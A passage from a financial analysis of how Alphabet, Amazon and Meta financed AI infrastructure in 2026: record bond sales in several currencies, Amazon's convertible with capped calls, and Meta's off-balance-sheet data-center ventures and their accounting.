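Alphabet will need more money soon. To meet its capex forecast, it must spend $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter. Its best quarter of 2026 so far brought in about $46 billion of operating cash, and matching that would leave a gap of $17 billion to $27 billion. Gerut reports that capex is expected to reach $300 billion in 2027. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet has also signed contracts for $924.4 billion of future purchases and $130.5 billion of leases that have yet to start. Alphabet will pay those bills over many years, some after 2031, but these commitments make it harder to cut spending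 if lenders become less willing to lend.

### The earlier sales of 2026

Alphabet had already borrowed heavily before August. On 9 February it sold $20 billion of dollar bonds in seven tranches. Within a day, it also sold its first bonds in British pounds (£5.5 billion) and Swiss francs (CHF 3.055 billion). Together, the sales raised nearly $32 billion, according to Semafor's *Google goes long with 100-year bond* (2026).

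In May Alphabet borrowed €9 billion and, for the first time, sold bonds in Canadian dollars (C$8.5 billion) and Japanese yen (¥576.5 billion). The Canadian-dollar sale was the largest corporate bond offering in Canada's history, according to Canadian Lawyer. Borrowing abroad gave Alphabet access to investors who buy few bonds in US dollars.

Alphabet's long-term debt rose from $46.5 billion at the end of 2025 to $98.2 billion at the end of June, before either August sale. At that point it held $242.5 billion in cash and marketable securities, so it was not borrowing for lack of money. But much of that sum came from gains on shares in other companies, and those gains can reverse. In the third quarter, Alphabet recorded an $8.7 billion loss on its shareholdings.

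### Who buys a 100-year bond

One £1 billion tranche of the February sterling sale matures in 2126. It pays a 6.125% coupon, and Semafor reported a planned spread of 120 basis points over British government bonds. Particle News, a news summary site, reported that investors bid for nearly ten times the amount on offer and described the bond as the first 100-year bond from a technology company since 1997.

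Pension funds and life insurers are the main buyers, because such long bonds protect them when interest rates fall. A pension fund measures its obligations by how much it would need to invest today to make all its future payments. When rates fall, that money would earn less, so the fund needs more of it. Bonds gain value when rates fall, and long bonds gain the most, which helps offset the increase. If yields dropped by one percentage point, a ten-year bond with a 6.125% coupon would gain about 8% and Alphabet's 100-year bond about 19%.

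A 40-year bond with the same coupon would gain about 17%, so the extra 60 years add little, because payments that far away are worth almost nothing today. At 6.125% interest, less than £3 million invested in 2026 would grow to £1 billion by 2126. About 91% of the bond's value when Alphabet sold it came from the first 40 years of interest. Buyers are therefore relying mostly on Alphabet to pay £61.25 million a year until the 2060s, and don't have to believe it will exist in 2126.

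A 100-year bond appeals to Alphabet because the interest rate is fixed and the company won't have to refinance the debt for a century, far longer than any server it buys will last.

The buyers take on several risks in return. The interest doesn't rise with inflation, so if inflation averages 2% a year, the payment in 2076 will buy only 37% of what the same sum bought in 2026. This makes the bond a poor match for pensions that increase with inflation. A one-point rise in yields would cut the bond's price by about 14%. Analysts cited by Particle News say Alphabet's new bonds also place few meaningful restrictions on the company. Alphabet kept borrowing after February, as it was free to do.

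## Amazon, the largest borrower: foreign currencies and a convertible bond

Amazon borrowed more in 2026 than any other company. According to Brill, it had sold about $99 billion of bonds by the autumn. In December it raised another $13 billion with a convertible bond, which lets investors profit if Amazon's share price rises far enough. Including that sale would lift the five hyperscalers' total for the year from roughly $300 billion to $313 billion.

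| Date (2026) | Amount | Orders | Fixed interest rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | about $38 billion | about $126 billion | not given |
| March | €14.5 billion (about $17 billion) | not given | 2.80% to 4.85% |
| 8 June | C$14 billion (about $10 billion) | not given | 3.40% to 5.00% |
| Early July | $25 billion | $62 billion at the peak, $41 billion at the end | 4.60% to 6.25% |
| 9 September | £4.25 billion (about $5.7 billion) | £10.65 billion at the end | about 5.2% to 6.7% |
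| 1 December | $13 billion, convertible | enough to cover the sale | 0.75% |

The euro terms come from Davis Polk's *Amazon.com €14.5 billion notes offering*, the July terms from Davis Polk's *Amazon.com $25 billion notes offering*, and the Canadian terms from Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). The sterling figures come from Business Quarter's *Amazon raises £4.25bn in sterling bond debut* (2026) and are yields, not coupons. The March dollar figure is the $63 billion of US dollar bonds in Brill's count minus July's $25 billion.

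The three foreign sales in the table add up to about $33 billion, or $3 billion less than Brill's figure for bonds in other currencies. Amazon has also sold bonds in Swiss francs, which probably explains the difference.

Amazon doesn't seem to have sold any bonds in October or November, when the other four hyperscalers were borrowing heavily. 金融界's *亚马逊拟发行130亿美元可转债，为互联网泡沫以来首次* (2026), which the site says was written by AI from third-party data, puts Amazon's long-term debt at $173 billion at the end of September and about $186 billion including the convertible. The convertible accounts for the $13 billion difference, so these figures don't include another large sale after September.

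### Weaker demand in July

Investors were much less eager in July than in March. Orders reached about $62 billion, but investors withdrew a third of them when the banks lowered the spread. The remaining $41 billion in orders was about 1.6 times the size of the sale, according to *Amazon returns to the bond market for at least $25bn* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Bank of America put July's orders at 2.5 times the amount sold, down from 3.2 times in March. The July figure matches peak orders, before investors dropped out, so the March figure is probably a peak too. According to 金融界, the bank also found that the July bonds performed worse after the sale than any new hyperscaler bonds since Meta's $30 billion sale in October 2025.

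Amazon also paid more than it had eight months earlier. In November 2025 its five-year bonds carried a coupon of 4.10% and its 30-year bonds 5.45%, according to Davis Polk's *Amazon.com $15 billion notes offering*. In July 2026 the coupons were 4.80% and 6.10%. Coupons rose by 65 to 75 basis points across the six maturities Amazon sold both times. As with Alphabet, higher Treasury yields caused some of the increase.

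Amazon told its banks in July that it didn't plan to issue any more debt in 2026. Like Alphabet's twice-a-year timetable, such a statement can reassure buyers. But Amazon raised its capex plan by $20 billion later that month. In September it sold the sterling bonds and arranged up to $80 billion in loans secured on its servers, and in December it sold the convertible. Investors have reason to give less weight to Amazon's next such statement, even though this one described a plan rather than a binding promise.

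### Why a US company borrows in other currencies

Selling bonds in foreign currencies brought Amazon new buyers, as it had for Alphabet. A Canadian pension fund, for example, pays pensions in Canadian dollars, so it prefers bonds that pay interest in the same currency. Amazon's C$14 billion sale in June was the largest corporate bond sale ever in Canadian dollars, according to *Amazon raises C$14 billion in record Canadian dollar bond sale* (Stanciuc, 2026). It broke the record Alphabet had set a month earlier.

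Selling bonds abroad in pounds also lets Amazon raise money without offering more dollar bonds to its US lenders. Fund managers usually limit how much they lend to any one company, and some of those lenders may have been near their limits by July.

Investors in these other markets can also tire of the same borrowers. Amazon's sterling sale drew orders for about 2.5 times the amount sold, but demand was notably weaker than for Alphabet's first sterling sale in February, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN)’s Debut Sterling Bond Sale Prices Bigger* (2026).

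Cost is harder to judge because Amazon spends mostly US dollars. Its five-year Canadian bonds pay 3.70%, which is 1.1 percentage points less than the 4.80% on the five-year US bonds it sold a month later. But if Amazon exchanges the Canadian dollars for US dollars without hedging, a rise in the Canadian dollar would make the debt more expensive to repay.

A company can remove that risk with a currency swap. The company and a bank exchange sums in different currencies, pay each other interest for the life of the bond, and then return the original sums. Amazon's filing on the Canadian sale doesn't mention a swap, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose Amazon swaps C$1.4 billion of the five-year bonds when US$1 buys C$1.40, and US interest rates are one percentage point higher than Canadian ones.

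| When | Amazon pays the bank | The bank pays Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | C$1.4 billion | US$1 billion |
| Each year | US$47 million | C$51.8 million |
| After five years | US$1 billion | C$1.4 billion |

Amazon passes the C$51.8 million on to its bondholders each year and uses the final C$1.4 billion to repay them. In effect, it has borrowed US$1 billion at 4.70%. The bank charges one percentage point more than the Canadian coupon because it gives up US dollars for Canadian dollars, which earn a lower interest rate.

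The same loan would cost $48 million a year at the 4.80% Amazon paid in the US, so the swap saves $1 million a year, although the coupons differ by $11 million. If US interest rates were 1.2 points higher than Canadian ones, the swapped loan would cost 4.90%, and borrowing in the US would be cheaper for Amazon.

The swap also fixes the cost of repayment. Without it, if the Canadian dollar strengthened until US$1 bought only C$1.20, Amazon would need about US$1.17 billion to repay the C$1.4 billion.

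Amazon doesn't need to swap all its foreign debt into dollars, because it can pay some of the interest from what its large businesses in Britain, Canada and the euro area earn. That may matter most for the sterling bonds, which don't look cheap. They yield up to about 6.7%, presumably on the 19-year bonds, while Amazon's 20-year dollar bonds in July had a 6.00% coupon. British government yields were high at the time. A swap into dollars could lower the cost if British interest rates were above American ones.

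### Record margins and a $42 billion cash shortfall

Amazon's business grew quickly while it borrowed. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) reported sales of $201.9 billion, up 12% from a year earlier, and an operating profit of $28.1 billion. Its operating margin of 13.9% was the highest in its history. Sales at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, rose 39.3% to $46 billion.

Amazon's capital spending was growing faster than its cash from operations. It forecast $220 billion for 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025, and the total includes robots, chips and satellites as well as data centers, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026).

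| Period | Free cash flow |
|---|---|
| Calendar year 2024 | $38.2 billion |
| Twelve months to September 2025 | $14.8 billion |
| Twelve months to September 2026 | –$42.4 billion |

The 2025 and 2026 figures are from Hürriyet Daily News' *Amazon prices $13 billion convertible bond sale*, and the 2024 figure is from Amazon's February results. Operating cash flow rose 29% over the latest year, so the shortfall came from higher spending.

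Amazon's long-term debt more than tripled over the same year, from $51 billion to $173 billion. According to 金融界, it had about $54 billion more cash than debt at the end of 2025, and about $67 billion more debt than cash at the end of September 2026. The free cash flow shortfall seems far too small to explain this $121 billion change in nine months. Amazon probably also spent heavily on things that free cash flow leaves out, such as stakes in other companies.

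Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors that customers were taking new computing capacity almost as fast as Amazon installed it. He expects AWS sales to grow 40% in each of the next two years. If he is right, much of the spending should pay for itself, but Amazon has to buy the equipment before customers pay to use it. Its shares fell 7% in after-hours trading following the results, a drop D'Innocenzio attributed partly to worries about how fast Amazon was using up cash.

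### How the convertible bond works

Amazon sold the convertible bond, which matures on 15 January 2030, to large institutions on 1 December and received the money on 4 December. The buyers could buy another $2 billion within 13 days, which would bring the sale to $15 billion. The terms below come from Newsroom America's *Amazon Prices $13 Billion of 0.75% Convertible Senior Notes Due 2030* (2026).

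An investor who lends $1,000 receives 0.75% interest, or $7.50 a year, and the right to convert the bond into the value of 2.9306 Amazon shares. Dividing $1,000 by 2.9306 gives the conversion price, about $341.23 a share. Amazon's shares closed at $262.48 on the day of the sale, so they must rise 30% before converting is worth more than taking the $1,000 back.

If the share price is $300 when the bond matures, 2.9306 shares are worth about $879, so the investor takes the $1,000 instead of converting. At $400 the shares are worth about $1,172, so the investor converts. Amazon pays the first $1,000 in cash and the other $172 in cash, shares or both, according to Second Order by TKN (2026), in *Amazon closes a $13 billion convertible, due 2030*.

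In return for this right, investors accept very little interest. Amazon pays $97.5 million a year in interest on the convertible. It would pay $598 million a year on $13 billion of ordinary debt at 4.60%, the rate on the three-year bonds it sold in July. The convertible therefore saves Amazon about $500 million a year in interest, or nearly $1.6 billion by January 2030.

An investor who chooses the convertible over the July bonds gives up about $120 of interest per $1,000 over that time. Amazon's shares would have to rise 46%, to about $382, to make up for it. Someone who bought Amazon shares instead would gain much more from such a rise, but would lose money if the shares fell. The convertible's owner would still get the $1,000 back unless Amazon defaulted.

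### The $1.39 billion hedge

If investors convert, Amazon has to give them extra cash or new shares. To limit the cost and the dilution, it spent $1.385 billion on contracts called capped calls. These pay Amazon when its share price is above the conversion price, but the payment stops growing once the price reaches $524.96, twice the share price on the day of the sale.

The bonds can be converted into the value of about 38.1 million shares. At a share price of $400, Amazon would owe investors about $2.2 billion on top of the $13 billion principal, and the capped calls should cover that extra amount. At $600, it would owe an extra $9.9 billion and receive about $7.0 billion from the capped calls, leaving it to pay the other $2.9 billion itself. If the shares never rise above $341.23, the capped calls pay nothing and Amazon loses the $1.385 billion it paid for them.

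That is a lot of money to prevent a small dilution. Amazon has more than 10 billion shares, so 38.1 million new ones would add less than 0.4%. Amazon would issue far fewer than that, because it repays the principal in cash. At a share price of $400, it would issue about 5.6 million shares if it paid the whole $2.2 billion in stock.

The hedge also uses up most of the interest saving. Amazon received $12.96 billion after the banks' discount and had just under $11.6 billion left after paying for the capped calls, but it has to repay $13 billion in 2030. That gap and the coupon together cost Amazon about 4.6% a year, almost exactly what it paid on three-year bonds in July. The cost will be higher if the shares end above $524.96.

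### Cheap money, or a sign that ordinary bonds had become costly?

The low coupon is the most obvious sign that Amazon simply wanted to borrow cheaply. Investors gave up most of their interest in exchange for a share in any further rise in Amazon's stock. AWS was growing at its fastest rate in nearly five years, which made that right more attractive. Investors had also started charging AI borrowers more in November, shortly before the sale, so an ordinary three-year bond would probably have cost Amazon more in December than in July. The convertible may therefore have saved Amazon some money, even after the cost of the hedge.

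The other reading rests mainly on what happened before the sale. The July bonds had sold poorly and then performed badly, and Amazon had since borrowed in pounds, taken out loans secured on its servers, and finally sold a convertible. It had last sold convertibles in the dot-com era, raising $1.25 billion in January 1999 and €690 million in February 2000. A company that can easily sell ordinary bonds has less reason to return to a kind of debt it hasn't used for more than 26 years.

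The all-in cost of about 4.6% supports this second reading, at least in a mild form. Amazon chose to spend most of the interest saving on the hedge, so the 0.75% coupon greatly understates what it is paying. In return, it raised $13 billion from investors who buy convertibles, without adding to the supply of ordinary Amazon bonds. This shows only that selling ordinary bonds might have required a larger concession, not that Amazon was unable to sell them.

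Reports differ on whether Amazon said the money would go to AI infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Amazon Announces $13 Billion Convertible-Bond Sale for Debt, AI Infrastructure* (2026) reported that Amazon had named it as one use. Morningstar's *Amazon Proposes $13 Billion Debt Offering* (2026) gives a broader list that doesn't include AI: debt repayment, acquisitions, investments, working capital and capital expenditure.

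Amazon spent $77.3 billion on capex in the third quarter, so the whole $13 billion sale would pay for about 15 days at that rate. Benjamin Black, an analyst at Deutsche Bank, expects its capex to rise to about $330 billion in 2027, which gives Amazon a strong reason to keep as many kinds of lenders available as it can.

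## Meta's data centers in Louisiana and Texas: debt kept off the balance sheet

Alphabet, Amazon and Meta list the bonds they sell as debt on their balance sheets. But the holding companies of Meta's partners borrowed about $40 billion for two large data centers, in Louisiana and Texas, and Meta doesn't report any of that as its own debt.

### How a company can use a data center without reporting the debt

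If Meta borrowed $10 billion to build a data center, its balance sheet would show a $10 billion building and $10 billion of debt. Instead, Meta can put the project in a separate company, called a special purpose vehicle (SPV), and sell most of that company to outside investors, who borrow most of the money they put in. The SPV finishes the building and rents it to Meta, and the investors use the rent to repay their lenders.

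Meta then reports only its own stake in the SPV and, once the lease starts, the rent it has committed to pay. US accounting rules require tenants to record future rent as a liability. A 20-year lease would therefore put much of the cost back on Meta's balance sheet, while a four-year lease with options to renew puts back much less.

Lenders wouldn't normally wait 20 years to be repaid when the lease lasts only four, so Meta reassures them with a residual value guarantee. If it leaves and the building is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta pays the difference.

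### Hyperion, October 2025

Meta first used this structure on a very large scale for Hyperion, a campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Meta (2025) announced that funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment company, would own 80% of the venture and Meta 20%. The two sides agreed to share development costs of about $27 billion.

That sum covers the buildings and the power, cooling and network connections, but not the servers. Hyperion's first phase is about two gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that everything except computing hardware costs $14 billion per gigawatt, which would come to $28 billion, close to the announced cost. By the same estimate, the hardware would cost another $60 billion. The venture therefore keeps only about a third of the full cost of the campus off Meta's balance sheet.

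Meta contributed land and half-finished buildings to the venture. Blue Owl's funds paid in about $7 billion at the start, and the venture passed about $3 billion in cash to Meta. Meta kept the right to use the whole project.

Blue Owl's funds hold their 80% through a company called Beignet Investor, which sold about $27 billion of bonds. The funds put in about $3 billion of their investors' money, according to 李's Wallstreetcn article *Meta为AI"烧钱"付出代价*. Roughly nine-tenths of Beignet's money was therefore borrowed. The fund manager Pimco bought about $18 billion of the bonds and BlackRock bought over $3 billion, according to 凤凰网's *现金奶牛变负债大户* (2026).

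Lenders competed for the deal mainly because of Meta's guarantee, as Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reported during the negotiations. Meta disclosed the exact terms in its regulatory filing for the first quarter of 2026. The leases begin in 2029 and last four years each, and Meta can renew them for up to 20 years in total. Rent for the first four years totals about $12.3 billion. The guaranteed value starts at about $28 billion and falls over time.

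Four years of rent is less than half of what Beignet borrowed, so bondholders can get all their money back only if Meta renews its lease, Meta pays on the guarantee, or someone else rents or buys the campus at a good price.

### El Paso, July 2026

Nine months later, Meta used nearly the same structure for a one-gigawatt campus in El Paso, Texas, with funds managed by BlackRock. Meta (2026) put the development cost at about $14 billion. Meta contributed $2.3 billion of land and unfinished buildings and took back about $1 billion in cash, leaving $1.3 billion in the venture. The BlackRock funds contributed $4.9 billion, which puts the split close to the agreed 20/80.

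Sopaipilla Investor, the holding company for BlackRock's funds, sold $12.55 billion of bonds due in 2048. S&P rated the bonds A+ and Fitch rated them AA-, both well within investment grade.

| | Hyperion, October 2025 | El Paso, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of 80% | Blue Owl funds | BlackRock funds |
| Development cost | $27 billion | $14 billion |
| Bonds sold | about $27 billion | $12.55 billion |
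| Spread over Treasuries | 225 basis points | about 275 basis points |
| Start of leases | 2029 | 2028 |
| Length of leases | four years, renewable up to 20 | four years, renewable up to 20 |
| Guaranteed value at the start | about $28 billion | about $13 billion |
| Length of guarantee | 16 years | 16 years |

Hyperion's spread is less certain than the other figures because it comes from invest24, a site with an investor's notes on Bloomberg's coverage. The El Paso spread comes from 李 and is measured against the ten-year Treasury. 金融界's *140亿美元落地得州数据中心园区！Meta(META.US)拉上资管巨头贝莱德(BLK.US)，再掀AI基建军备赛* (2026) gives 287.5 basis points over Treasuries of the same maturity.

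The El Paso deal has nearly the same terms as the Hyperion deal. In both, the guaranteed value starts about 4% above the amount of bonds sold. The holding companies' 80% share of the development cost is $21.6 billion for Hyperion and $11.2 billion for El Paso, and both companies borrowed more than that. The extra money probably pays the bondholders' interest during construction, when the sites earn no rent.

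Shortly before the El Paso sale, investors wanted a yield above 7%, about 0.4 percentage points more than on Hyperion, according to *Meta Platforms (NASDAQ: META) Faces Higher Borrowing Costs* (Prior, 2026). The final yield was about 7.5%. An extra 0.5 percentage points on $12.55 billion costs about $63 million a year, which Meta presumably pays through its rent.

Demand was also weak. Investors ordered about $20 billion, or 1.6 times the amount sold, and the banks couldn't lower the spread during the sale as they usually do. The bonds rose in price when trading began, so the higher yield attracted buyers.

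On the day of the El Paso sale, Hyperion's bonds traded at a spread about 50 basis points lower than the new bonds, 李 reported. That was close to Hyperion's original spread, which suggests that investors still trusted Meta's backing but wanted a higher return for taking on another $12.55 billion of very similar debt.

Meta executives have told bankers and fund managers that the company might have to raise hundreds of billions of dollars for AI infrastructure. They have also discussed further deals with firms including Blackstone.

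### The three accounting tests

Whether Meta has to report the debt depends on who controls the venture, how many years of rent Meta counts, and how likely it is to pay on the guarantee.

A company controls a special-purpose vehicle (SPV) if it can direct the activities that matter most to the SPV's finances and stands to gain or lose a significant amount from them. It must then consolidate the SPV, which means adding the SPV's assets and debts to its own accounts.

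Meta put its maximum possible loss on Hyperion at $45.99 billion at the end of March 2026. That includes the guarantee, the first four years of rent, Meta's stake, and the money it still has to contribute. Meta's own long-term debt at the time was $58.75 billion.

Meta's case therefore rests on its claim that it doesn't control the decisions that most affect the venture's finances, which it says are those about finding new tenants or selling the buildings. This argument has some logic, because the rent is largely predictable while Meta stays, and the big uncertainty is what the campus would be worth if Meta left.

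But Meta manages the construction and the property, and the campus will need a new tenant only if Meta decides to leave. The guarantee also protects the venture from much of the uncertainty about the campus's value. *Meta spun off a $27 billion data center project* (2026) adds that Meta knows how to run data centers, while Blue Owl is an investment company.

A tenant's lease liability is based on rent for the years it can't cancel, plus any renewals it is "reasonably certain" to make. Meta's $12.3 billion covers only Hyperion's first four years, or about $3.1 billion a year. If Meta stayed for 20 years at the same rent, it would pay about $62 billion. The $12.3 billion doesn't go on the balance sheet as a lease liability until the leases begin in 2029.

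According to 凤凰网, Meta and its partners chose four-year leases so that credit rating agencies wouldn't treat the arrangement as long-term Meta debt.

Meta has to record a liability for the guarantee only if it will probably have to pay. In its first-quarter report, it judged that payment was not probable, so it recorded no liability.

Meta can treat renewal as uncertain and a guarantee payment as unlikely because the accounting rules test each possibility separately, and the structure takes advantage of that. Suppose there is a 60% chance that Meta renews, a 25% chance that it leaves and has to pay on the guarantee, and a 15% chance that it leaves and owes nothing. Renewal isn't reasonably certain and a guarantee payment isn't probable, so Meta would report neither, even though there would be an 85% chance that it pays something beyond the first four years.

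### Who pays if Meta leaves after four years

Suppose a campus costs $10 billion and the holding company sells $10 billion of bonds, about the same proportion as at Hyperion. After four years, the company still owes $9 billion, and the guaranteed value has also fallen to $9 billion. Meta decides not to renew its lease, and the venture sells the campus. For simplicity, bondholders receive their money before the venture's owners do.

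| Campus sells for | Meta pays on the guarantee | Bondholders receive | Left for the owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| $11 billion | $0 | $9 billion | $2 billion |
| $9 billion | $0 | $9 billion | $0 |
| $5 billion | $4 billion | $9 billion | $0 |
| $1 billion | $8 billion | $9 billion | $0 |

If the campus has lost half its original value, it sells for $5 billion and Meta pays the missing $4 billion. The bondholders lose nothing, but the fund investors lose everything they put in and Meta loses its stake.

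Meta would also have paid about $4.6 billion in rent over four years, assuming a $10 billion campus leased at Hyperion's rate. The $4 billion guarantee payment would bring its total cost to about $8.6 billion. Without the guarantee, bondholders would receive only $5 billion of the $9 billion owed to them.

The dates in the El Paso deal seem designed to protect bondholders until the bonds mature in 2048, 20 years after the leases are due to start. Meta can leave after four, eight, 12 or 16 years, and the guarantee covers the first 16 years. If Meta renews at year 16, it owes rent until year 20. Bondholders still face the risk that Meta can't pay or that the guarantee's conditions aren't met, but they rely little on what the buildings are worth.

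The guarantee would also tend to cost Meta money at a bad time. Meta would be most likely to leave if it needed much less computing power than it expected. Other AI companies might then need less too, and a huge campus in rural Louisiana would be hard to rent or sell.

### Shared risk or hidden obligations?

Meta's main argument for these deals is flexibility. Nobody knows how much computing power Meta will need in 2033, when Hyperion's first leases end. If it borrowed $27 billion and built the campus itself, it would own the buildings whether it needed them or not. Under the lease it can leave, and if the campus has kept its value, it owes nothing beyond the rent already paid. Partners also let Meta build faster while using less of its own cash.

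Lenders such as Pimco and BlackRock are experienced investors who can assess the lease terms and chose to take part. They receive a higher yield for accepting a more complicated bond. Alphabet, which has a stronger credit rating, sold 40-year bonds in early August at a spread of 130 basis points, less than half the El Paso spread. Meta has also published the main terms and its maximum loss on Hyperion, so a careful shareholder can find them.

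Critics reply that most investors look at reported debt, which leaves out money Meta will very likely pay. Jonathan Weil of the *Wall Street Journal*, who questioned Enron's accounting in 2000, a year before it collapsed, called Meta's treatment of Hyperion aggressive in November 2025. He found some of the assumptions behind it implausible, especially those about control and about whether other tenants could use buildings designed closely around Meta's needs. US senators have also criticized this kind of AI financing as opaque, ifeng.com (凤凰网) reported.

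Meta's auditor, EY, listed the Hyperion decision as a critical audit matter in the company's 2025 annual report, a label for important items that were especially hard to check. EY said Meta had to use significant judgment to decide which activities matter most to the venture and who directs them.

Weil called this a red flag. In *Beyond the hype*, the accounting writers deepquarry and McKenna disagree, though they think investors should pay attention. They point out that auditors use the label for many complicated but ordinary decisions, and that EY accepted Meta's accounting. EY's note therefore shows neither that Meta broke the rules nor that its accounting was cautious. In December 2025 Ella Karafiat, an accounting fellow at the Securities and Exchange Commission, said that AI data center deals raise difficult questions about who controls the companies involved.

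The critics are right about the economics, even if Meta has followed the rules. In the example above, outside investors lose at most their own small stake, and Meta covers the rest. The rating agencies appear to agree with the critics. S&P gave the El Paso bonds a high rating even though all the rent comes from a single tenant with a four-year lease, which makes sense only if S&P expects Meta to keep paying in some form. Meta gains some flexibility, but using it would be expensive when Meta would most want to.

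### How large the unreported commitments are

Analysts' estimates of such commitments across the industry range from $120 billion to $1.65 trillion because they include different things.

| Estimate | Companies | What it includes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $120 billion | Oracle, xAI, Meta and CoreWeave | Data center spending moved into SPVs | *Financial Times*, in 凤凰网 |
| Over $850 billion | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and others | Data center leases that hadn't begun by mid-2026 | 金融界 |
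| $1.2 trillion | Hyperscalers | Off-balance-sheet deals that Moody's considers similar to debt | Moody's, in Ma |
| $1.65 trillion | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | Leases and long-term purchase contracts | Nikkei, in Ma |

Only the lowest figure is limited to deals like Hyperion, though it includes some companies that are much weaker tenants than Meta. It probably dates from late 2025, before the El Paso deal. The lease total comes from 金融界's *Meta未来数据中心租赁承诺增至2790亿美元 环比增长53%* (2026) and is close to part of the Moody's estimate. Moody's attributed more than $820 billion of its $1.2 trillion to data centers still under construction.

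Nikkei's total is the largest because it adds contracts to buy things such as chips and servers. The total had grown eightfold in four years and exceeded the $1.35 trillion of debt that the five companies reported. Meta accounted for $420 billion of it, according to Webull's *Meta Platforms Has $420 Billion in Hidden Debt, and It’s Growing*. At the end of March, Meta listed $182.9 billion of leases that hadn't begun and $237.7 billion of contracts it couldn't cancel. These add up to $420.6 billion, so Nikkei almost certainly used them.

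Meta's leases that hadn't begun had nearly doubled to $355.7 billion by the end of September, according to 金融界's *Meta未来支出承诺总额飙升至8250亿美元 主要投向AI算力与基础设施* (2026). These leases cover energy infrastructure as well as data centers, and start at various dates up to 2036. Contracts that Meta can't cancel had reached $454.5 billion, according to both that article and Rijo's *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (2026). Many of these contracts are for renting computing power from other companies or buying electricity, and some are for consumer devices.

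Meta may also have to buy up to $14.7 billion of cloud computing over five years if the provider can't sell it to anyone else. That brings Meta's total commitments to about $825 billion.

Nikkei's estimate is therefore well out of date. Alphabet's purchase contracts and future leases came to about $1.05 trillion in the autumn. Alphabet and Meta together now have more of these commitments than Nikkei counted for all five companies.

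Not all of these commitments are debt, however. A borrower has already received the money it must repay, while a company that agrees to buy $1 billion of computing power next year has yet to receive anything, and revenue from that computing power may cover the cost of the contract. Moody's focus on debt-like deals is a better guide to how much the companies effectively owe, and Moody's still found that their investment-grade ratings were in no immediate danger.

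Adding up future payments overstates the cost of long leases, as it does for Alphabet's 40-year bonds. At an interest rate of 6%, 20 years of rent at $1 billion a year totals $20 billion but is worth only about $11.5 billion today.

The totals are more likely to be too low for Hyperion and El Paso. Meta's lease figures count only the years it has committed to, so Hyperion adds only about $12 billion. The figures don't appear to include the two guarantees, which start at a combined $41 billion, or the roughly $49 billion in further rent Meta would pay if it stayed at Hyperion for the full 20 years.

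## Meta's bond sales of November 2026 and the rising cost of AI borrowing

Meta has also borrowed in its own name, through three large dollar bond sales in just over a year. The spread on its 30-year bonds more than doubled between the first sale and the third. Even at the third, investors ordered almost four times the amount on offer.

### Three dollar sales in just over a year

| | October 2025 | April 2026 | November 2026 |
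|---|---|---|---|
| Amount sold | $30 billion | $25 billion | $15 billion |
| Peak orders | about $125 billion | $96 billion | $58 billion |
| Orders as a multiple of the sale | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| 30-year spread | 98 basis points | about 130 basis points | 220 basis points |
| Five-year coupon | 4.20% | not given | 5.85% |
| Seven-year coupon | 4.60% | not given | 6.25% |
| 30-year yield | 5.64% | not given | about 7.5% |

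Meta's *Pricing Term Sheet* (2025) gives the October terms, and Bloomberg's *Meta Sells $25 Billion of Debt as Investor Worry, Fatigue Builds* (2026) gives the orders for the first two sales. Reuters' *Meta raises $15 billion in five-part US bond sale* (2026) lists the November coupons. 金融界's *Meta拟发行150亿美元跨境债 认购订单达发行规模3.9倍* (2026) reports November's orders and spread, which it puts nearly 90 basis points above April's. April's 30-year spread was therefore about 130 basis points, and most of the increase came after the April sale.

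The 7.5% yield is less certain, because it comes from an automatically generated news item, DoNews' *Meta发行150亿美元优先票据，AI融资成本上升* (2026). But it fits the other evidence, since subtracting the spread leaves a 30-year Treasury yield of 5.3%, close to the 5.24% that the bond investor Jeffrey Gundlach cited in September.

If the figure is right, Meta's 30-year borrowing cost rose by about 1.9 percentage points in a year. Higher Treasury yields account for about a third of that, and the wider spread for the rest. Thirty-year bonds bought in October 2025 would have lost more than a fifth of their value by November 2026, before counting interest.

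Borrowing was unusually cheap for Meta in October 2025, so comparing with that month makes the later increase look a little larger. In August 2024 Meta had paid a spread of 115 basis points on bonds due in 2054, according to PitchBook's *Meta completes 30b bond deal amid AI investment surge*. The later spread of 220 basis points is still nearly twice that, and almost the same as the spread on the more complicated Hyperion bonds in October 2025.

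Meta raised about $25 billion from its dollar and euro bonds, beating its target of at least $20 billion. Some early reports make the November sale look like a disappointment against that target, but the target covered dollar and euro bonds together, according to Reuters' *Meta eyes at least $20 billion from potential bond offerings* (2026).

If the spread on every November tranche had widened as much as the spread on the 30-year bonds, Meta would pay about $183 million more in interest a year, or roughly 0.1% of its expected capital spending for 2026.

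### Why Meta paid more than Alphabet in euros

On 4 November, the day after the dollar sale, Meta sold its first euro bonds, raising €9 billion in six tranches due between 2031 and 2065. Investors placed orders for €53 billion of the bonds, a record for a company's bond sale in Europe. The previous record was €31 billion, for the brewer AB InBev in 2016, according to Ehsan (2026) in *Meta Paid 1.4 Times What Alphabet Did to Borrow in Euros*.

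The coupons run from 4.3% to 6.4%, and Rijo (2026) calculates in *Meta borrows €9bn in euros, at up to 6.4% until 2065* that the bonds cost Meta about €479 million in interest a year. The 2031 notes pay 1.55 percentage points less than Meta's dollar notes due the same year. As with Amazon's Canadian bonds, much of that gap would disappear if Meta swapped the money into dollars.

Alphabet had sold €6 billion of bonds two days earlier, which allows an unusually close comparison. Meta's spreads over euro mid-swaps, a standard benchmark for euro interest rates, were 1.39 to 1.50 times as wide as Alphabet's at similar maturities. For example, Meta paid 263 basis points over that benchmark on notes due in 2044, and Alphabet paid 185 on notes due in 2045.

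The difference in total yield was smaller, because both companies pay the same benchmark rate on top. Meta's yields were 0.27 to 0.77 percentage points higher, or €2.7 million to €7.7 million a year on €1 billion of bonds.

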